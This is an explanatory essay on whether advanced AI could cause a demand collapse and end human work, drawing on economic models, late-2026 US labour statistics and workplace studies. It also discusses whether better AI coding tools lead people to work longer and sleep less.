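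Both models rule out a demand shortfall by assumption, so neither is evidence that one is unlikely. Korinek and Suh assume a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages fall, the same household receives the money as a return on its machines and then spends or invests it. Restrepo likewise assumes that the economy uses all its resources as productively as it can. Someone who fears a collapse could accept the math in both papers and still object that real workers and owners are different people.

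Such a fear spread on Wall Street two months before Altman's post. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the stock market has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs by buying more AI, which leads to more layoffs. One laid-off product manager, who earned $180,000 a year, now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Because the highest-paid 10% of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, losing a fairly small number of well-paid jobs does a lot of damage. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households.

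Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Citrini Research called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". Near the end, it writes that "repricing is not the same as collapse", and even in the scenario most people still have jobs.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the spending problem works. Suppose that workers spend all their income, owners spend 60% of theirs, and another 16 of spending, such as investment and government purchases, doesn't depend on income. If workers receive 60% of income, total spending equals output when output is 100: workers earn and spend 60, owners earn 40 and spend 24, and the independent spending adds 16. In general, output settles at the independent spending divided by the share of total income that people save. Here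 owners save 40% of their 40% share, so output is 16/0.16 = 100.

Now suppose AI triples what the economy can produce, to 300, and cuts the labour share to 5%. Out of an income of 100, workers now spend 5 and owners spend 57. Independent spending is still 16, so total spending is 78. Firms that sell only 78 pay out only 78 in income, which leads to spending of about 64 in the next round. Output keeps shrinking until it settles at 16/0.38, or about 42, which is less than half its original level despite the tripled capacity.

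Owners gain nothing from this, since they earned 40 before and now earn 95% of 42, which is also about 40. Their income can't rise until somebody spends more, so workers bear the whole loss, and their income drops from 60 to about 2. Each firm cut wages to keep more of its revenue, but because they all did so, their total revenue fell from 100 to 42.

The owners would have good reason to stop, but competition may prevent them. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), each firm gets the full saving from its own layoffs but bears only part of the lost sales. For example, an industry might have seven firms, where a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same job for $30. Laid-off workers replace 30% of their lost pay, and they used to spend half their income on the industry's products. Each layoff then saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales, of which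 the firm itself loses only $5. If automation also gets harder with each task, the firms automate nearly twice as much as would maximise their joint profits, even though they can all see what is happening.

This is a good account of why firms might go too far, but it doesn't show output falling. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let prices drop until customers buy everything the firms make. Their model shows wages and profits shrinking in money terms, but they point out that lower prices let each dollar buy more. They describe the problem as a structural vulnerability and don't claim that the crisis has begun.

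Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models the Citrini spiral mathematically and finds three possible outcomes. New kinds of work may appear fast enough to absorb everyone, the labour share may fall and then stabilise, or it may spiral to zero. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves and spreads compared with how fast new tasks appear. Chen calls his paper a stress test rather than a forecast. He makes the spiral stronger than it need be by assuming that the shares of income workers and owners spend always add up to 100%, so if workers spend 90% of their income, owners spend only 10% of theirs. It is also hard to see how the labour share could reach zero when, in his central case, AI ends up doing only about half of all tasks.

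### Prices, investment and transfers

The example leaves out everything that might bring spending back. The table shows how much would have to change.

| Case | Share of income going to people who spend it all | Share that owners spend | Independent spending | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | 60% | 16 | 100 |
| After AI, with no other change | 5% | 60% | 16 | 42 |
| Enough investment or public spending to restore the old output | 5% | 60% | 38 | 100 |
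| Enough to use all the new capacity | 5% | 60% | 114 | 300 |
| Owners spend almost everything | 5% | 94.4% | 16 | 300 |
| Large transfers to households | About 87% | 60% | 16 | 300 |

The first remedy is lower prices. If firms can't sell their goods, they cut prices, and people's savings then buy more. A central bank can also cut interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper and encourages firms to invest. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, says it is widely believed that AI will lower inflation by raising productivity. Altman expects prices to fall and regards this as a sign of abundance. But falling prices make debts harder to repay, because a mortgage payment stays the same while the borrower's wage shrinks. Central banks also can't cut interest rates far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money.

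Another reason Citrini Research doubted rate cuts was that even at zero interest, an AI agent could do the $180,000 product manager's job for $200 a month. That is a good argument that cheap credit won't get her old job back, but a weaker one about the economy as a whole, which can recover if somebody else spends the money she used to spend.

Investment is a bigger problem for the Citrini scenario. The labour share in the memo falls from 56% to 46%. Brian Albrecht points out in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that the rest of the income goes to owners, who spend some of it and save the rest, and that those savings finance investment. Technology companies in the memo also spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Albrecht objects that Citrini Research needs consumption to collapse while investment booms, and doesn't reconcile the two.

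The example supports him for a change of that size. If the labour share fell from 56% to 46% and nothing else changed, output would fall from 91 to 74, a terrible slump. But independent spending would only have to rise from 16 to about 20 to prevent this, and a boom in data centres could plausibly provide that increase. If the labour share were 5%, independent spending would have to rise to 38 just to restore the old output, and to 114, or 38% of output, to use all the new capacity.

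Even 38% isn't absurd if machines are profitable enough. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the household ends up saving and investing 56% of output, because capital earns half its value every year. But investment also adds capacity, so the economy has more to sell the following year. Owners will keep investing only if they expect that they, other people or a government will eventually want the extra goods.

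Savings therefore don't automatically turn into investment, and Albrecht's objection is weaker for an extreme case like AGI. Alex Imas describes the conditions for a real collapse in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* If most people have no money and the owners already have all they want, firms cut both production and investment, and output falls even though technology has improved. Imas also discusses "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation reduces saving, so the capital stock shrinks and output falls. This is nearly the opposite of the problem in the Citrini economy, which saves too much. The two problems need different remedies, so anyone who predicts a collapse should specify which one they expect.

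Governments can also give people money to spend, as OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would do. In the example, using all capacity through transfers alone requires about 87% of all income to reach people who spend everything they get. Wages provide 5%, so the government would have to transfer roughly 82% of national income from owners, which means taxing everything they earn at about 86%. Restoring the old output of 100 would take a tax of about 58%. In practice, a government would probably combine smaller transfers with public investment and borrowing. With so much capacity idle, it could borrow or create a lot of money before prices started to rise.

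Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a universal basic income would support spending but wouldn't change any firm's reason to replace workers. They recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is $30 in the seven-firm example. The tax would correct the excess automation, but it wouldn't be enough for a world after AGI, where almost all the income goes to owners even if no firm automates too much.

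Other critics challenged the Citrini essay more broadly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the trading firm said the essay ignored basic macroeconomics. According to *The Convergence Problem*, Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, while Mike Konczal used standard macroeconomic models to examine the essay's claims about distribution. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Noah Smith noted that AI companies' announcements of new abilities had often moved share prices, but this time a scenario alone had done so. The fall in share prices shows that investors were nervous, but it is not evidence that the spiral would happen.

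The pessimistic result requires more than a very low labour share. Owners must keep saving a large part of a growing income, firms must find little worth investing in, and the government must let this continue for years. The last condition seems the least likely, because a government facing tens of millions of angry voters and warehouses full of unsold goods would have strong reason to send people money. But it might act late. Citrini Research called time "the real villain", and a deep slump while Congress debates a response is much easier to imagine than a permanent collapse.

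### Why people might keep working

Even if AI is better than people at everything, employing people may still be worthwhile. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, discusses this using a common comparison in which AGIs are to people as people are to ants. An AGI that spends an hour on a simple job gives up whatever else it could have done in that hour, so it may be better to leave the job to a person. Restrepo's electrician keeps her job for this reason. The argument depends on compute remaining scarce, and even then her wage could be low.

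Some jobs may not be worth automating. If it took $40 of compute an hour to replace a waiter, and waiters were willing to work for $25, the compute would go to something more valuable, such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo had concluded this about most human work, but in his paper he calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. He also shows that these jobs can't make people rich, because machines would replace waiters once they cost more than $40 an hour.

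People may also want a human to do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give the examples of priests, judges and lawmakers. If society reserves enough work for people, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. But when Korinek and Suh slow automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible, the economy eventually loses almost all of the output it could have had. The preference for humans may not last either. If AI judges proved clearly fairer, it would be hard to defend keeping human ones. Restrepo also doubts that parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. Live music and restaurants seem safer, since the human is often part of what customers pay for.

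None of these models includes rivalry for status, which Altman also expects to keep people striving. Even if machines built everyone a better house, not everyone could have the best view in town. People who care about such things might work long hours to outbid their neighbours, however rich they all were. But wages would be of little help, because someone who owns part of a data centre could easily outbid a waiter.

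All of this assumes that people want the jobs, which depends on what other income they have. People with no savings or support have to take whatever the market pays, but a generous government payment would let them refuse. The policies that would prevent an economic collapse could therefore make the other half of the first line more accurate. In the worked example, transfers large enough to use all the new capacity would give households about $16 for every dollar they earned in wages. Some people would still work for companionship, interest or prestige, but very few would need the money.

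## What employment figures and workplace studies show

No data exist from a world after AGI, so employment figures can only show whether anything like the post's first line had begun by late 2026. The second line is easier to test because it describes someone with a very good AI tool in the present, and several researchers have measured how working hours change when people get such tools.

### American jobs in late 2026

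The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1% in October, according to Sellers (2026) in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, an article for the trade site HRD America. The figure comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *How the Government Measures Unemployment* that interviewers ask what people did in a particular week, and never whether they are unemployed. Anyone who did any paid work counts as employed. People count as unemployed if they had no job, had actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could have started. Those who have given up looking are in neither group.

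The unemployment rate is a poor way to test the claim that no one will work. If machines did everything and people stopped applying for jobs, unemployment would be close to zero. A better measure is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job, which was 59.3% in October and had hardly moved since January, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

Employers' payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 86,000. This figure comes from a separate survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, in which a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, called the drop ordinary monthly noise. However, the Bureau also removed 78,000 jobs from its estimates for September and October, and Sellers noted that the average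 spell of unemployment had reached 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021. Employers were laying off few people but also hiring few, which is hard on people without jobs but far from an economic collapse.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where 163.6 million people have jobs. The bank's economists included a layoff only if the company announced it and gave AI as the reason, so they missed vacancies that nobody advertised and teams that shrank as people left. But companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which Altman calls AI washing. These errors push the count in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is larger.

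The monthly numbers give some reason to distrust companies' explanations for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 in May and only 1,265 in October. That 97% drop does not reflect a decline in AI's ability to replace people. Goldman's economists used a model to estimate AI's net effect, which as of June was about 11,000 lost jobs a month in the affected industries.

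The same Goldman note estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend. Lichtenberg rightly warns against comparing this figure directly with the layoffs. The layoff figure counts announced cuts, while the construction figure estimates how far an industry has departed from its usual path, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished.

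The most worrying estimate is that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are missing. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported on the study behind it, by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The researchers extended the growth of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million. Employment has fallen by only about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 or so are jobs that would have been added if the earlier growth had continued. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", which would explain why Goldman's count doesn't include them.

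It is harder to tell how much of this gap is due to AI. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause, at least at first, because the continuing fall in white-collar employment began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies could have replaced anyone with it. Demand for office workers has also picked up recently. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that openings in October reached their highest rate since May 2024, led by finance and professional services. The hiring rate barely moved, but employers who no longer needed office staff would be unlikely to advertise for more.

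Altman admitted in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the wider economy. That is bad news for graduates, but far from elimination. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) also found falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark. But the fall was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, so chatbots probably weren't the cause, at least up to the end of 2024.

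### Why this can't settle what happens after AGI

A healthy labour market in 2026 is compatible with either view of the post's first line. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within 20 years, wages rise a little before they collapse, so the early figures would look much like today's. Most employers also haven't adopted the AI that already exists. Goldman, citing a Census Bureau survey, put the share of American workplaces that use it at 25%.

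Low layoffs in a growing economy are also less reassuring than they seem. Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If they do so again, AI layoffs could stay low for years and then jump in a recession. Such a jump wouldn't prove the first line right, since Altman's more hopeful story also includes a painful transition.

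Employment figures can test forecasts that give dates. Citrini Research's scenario puts American unemployment at 10.2% in June 2028, which would require a rise of more than six percentage points in 19 months. The first line of Altman's post gives no date and applies only once AGI exists, so no earlier jobs report can refute it.

### Whether people with AI tools work longer

The study closest to the second line is by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley. They described it in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work, It Intensifies It*, published in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Ye spent eight months observing staff at an American technology company with 200 employees and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that she hadn't set out to show that AI adds to work, but noticed the pattern as she observed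 the staff.

She saw work intensification, meaning that people do more work, faster or for longer hours, after a tool makes them more productive. Employees often did this without being asked. They took on tasks that used to belong to colleagues or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the natural pauses in the day disappeared. They also worked on several things at once, and some ran several AI agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

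People described momentum and a feeling of new ability while working with AI. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Altman's sleepless programmer expresses only the momentum and the feeling of new ability.

Ye and Ranganathan provide good evidence of how intensification happens but weak evidence of how common it is. They studied one company, in an industry where many people like new software, and had no comparison group without AI. Their published findings also don't quantify the extra hours.

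In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, working time changed more in occupations exposed to AI. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which an interviewer takes each person through the previous day in 15-minute steps. Their sample covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and leaves out the technology industry, to focus on people who use AI rather than build it. They measured each occupation's exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents.

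Working in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking, rather than one a quarter of the way up, is associated with an extra 3.75 hours of work a week, or 45 minutes per working day. People in exposed occupations gave up time for relaxing, socialising and travelling, but relatively little screen time.

This effect is large for a chatbot's first year, perhaps suspiciously so. The diaries don't record whether anyone used ChatGPT, so the study can measure only exposure, not use. Anything else that lengthened office workers' days in 2023 could look like an effect of AI, although Jiang and colleagues adjusted for yearly changes within each industry and state. The sample also includes unemployed people who had a recent occupation, so part of the increase could come from more people having jobs rather than from longer workdays.

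Humlum and Vestergaard measured individual chatbot use by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI is especially likely to affect, including software developers, accountants and teachers. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. The average effect on both hours and earnings was zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. For hours, that is about 45 minutes of Denmark's standard 37-hour week. Recorded hours did not change even for people who used chatbots every day.

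*Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saved by using chatbots at 3% of working time. In the later version, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had also taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. So the Danish workers may have been busier without working longer hours.

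The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish records contain the hours that employers report, which would probably leave out the time a salaried employee spends sending prompts at home in the evening. A time diary should include that work. The studies also make different comparisons. If clients and managers come to expect more from everyone in an occupation, AI users and non-users will both work longer. Comparing the two groups would then show no difference, while comparing occupations would show the longer hours.

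Other figures are weaker evidence. The average American workweek was 34.4 hours in October 2026, up from 34.2 a year earlier, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only paid time and averages across all kinds of workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a finding by ActivTrak, a seller of staff-monitoring software, that people who use AI on the job work 90 minutes a day more than those who don't. That is twice the effect in the time diaries. But people with too much to do have the most reason to try AI, so their long hours may be a cause of their AI use rather than a result of it.

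None of this evidence applies well to Codex. The diaries end in 2023 and the Danish records in 2024, and both studies are mainly about chatbots, which answer a question and then wait for the next one. Ye observed people running agents, but only at one company. The best reason to think coding agents have a stronger effect than chatbots is theoretical.

### Why a better tool might cost sleep

When people become more productive, they can give up more income by sleeping instead of working. A freelance programmer who earns $50 an hour gives up $50 by sleeping an hour longer. If an AI agent triples her output and her pay, she gives up $150, so she has a reason to work more. But she can also earn her old daily income of $400 in 2 hours and 40 minutes, so she can rest more without earning less than before.

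Which effect wins depends on what she wants and what else she has. In a common textbook case, where a 1% rise in income is worth the same to her however rich she is, and likewise for free time, she works

h = (T − aN/w) / (1 + a)

hours a day. Here T is the 24 hours available, w is what she earns per hour, N is her daily income from other sources, and a is the weight she gives to free time, including sleep, compared with money. If a is 2 and she has no other income, she works eight hours whether she earns $50 or $150, because the two effects cancel exactly. If she also gets $200 a day from investments, she works 5.3 hours at the lower rate and 7.1 at the higher one. A better tool therefore does most to lengthen the day of someone who is already comfortable, which may be why this kind of enthusiasm is easy to find among technology executives. If her other income rose to $600 a day while she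 still earned $50 an hour, she would stop working altogether.

Most employees aren't in her position, because their pay doesn't rise with their output, at least not quickly. Humlum and Vestergaard found no gain in average earnings even among people who reported large gains in productivity. Such workers don't get the extra income that would let them take more time off, and pressure from employers can push their hours up. This fits the American diaries, where Jiang and colleagues found the biggest increases in hours among workers with little bargaining power. They also found that hours rose more where AI made it easier for employers to monitor staff working from home. A good part of the extra work in their data may therefore come from pressure by bosses and competitors, rather than from a fear of missing out like that of the speaker in the second line.

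Some people work more because they enjoy it. Gans's *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* models workers who voluntarily put unpaid time into tasks they like. In the model, two jobs with identical payrolls can involve quite different amounts of work, so pay records are a poor way to find people like Altman's programmer.

Agents add a complication because they can work while their owner sleeps. If an agent could run all night, its owner's sleep would hold up almost no work, but an agent that stops earlier sits idle until someone wakes up to restart it. The table uses made-up numbers to compare two ways of sleeping for eight hours, ignoring the few minutes each check takes.

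| How long the agent runs before it needs a person | Agent's work during one eight-hour sleep | Agent's work during four two-hour naps |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | Half an hour | 2 hours |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 8 hours or more | 8 hours | 8 hours |

Splitting up sleep gains an hour and a half of the agent's work in the first case, six hours in the second and nothing in the third. The temptation to do so is therefore strongest when agents can do useful work alone but can't yet run unsupervised until morning. It should fade as they improve, and nobody would have a reason to wake during the night to check on an AGI that needed no supervision.

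The known examples, such as Matt Wiese's naps timed around his Claude allowance, Wes McKinney's shorter nights and the night worker in Altman's story, are anecdotes. People repeat such stories because the habits are unusual, so the stories can't show how many programmers do the same.

Wiese's schedule also gave him less than one extra allowance a day. Allowances renew every five hours, so someone who is awake for 16 hours in a row can start four a day, and getting up for every renewal raises the average to 4.8. He could have avoided breaking up his sleep by buying a larger subscription.

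### What polyphasic sleep does to people

Enthusiasts for polyphasic sleep claim it lets them thrive on as little as two hours a day. The National Sleep Foundation, an American non-profit, had a panel of experts review the evidence, and Matthew Weaver and colleagues published the results in the journal *Sleep Health* in 2021. They started with 40,672 publications that might be relevant, read 2,023 in full and kept 22. They excluded ordinary naps and siestas, so their conclusions don't apply to someone who sleeps through the night and dozes after lunch.

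Weaver and colleagues found no evidence that polyphasic sleep schedules have benefits. They concluded that these schedules, and the sleep loss that comes with them, are associated with worse physical health, mental health and performance. They advised against cutting sleep substantially or breaking it into many pieces.

Twenty-two papers is a small evidence base, and much of the harm may come from sleeping too little rather than from splitting sleep up. The harm would be less clear for a programmer who got eight hours in four naps than for one who got only two hours. But the second line is about someone who wants more time to work, and polyphasic sleep provides that only if it reduces total sleep.

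Even then, giving up sleep to work more can easily reduce a person's total output. Someone who extends a ten-hour workday to twelve by sleeping less works 20% longer, but gets less done if tiredness cuts hourly output by more than a sixth. Checking an agent's code for mistakes takes judgement, and Ye told Counts that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgement and increase errors, even among people who sleep normally.
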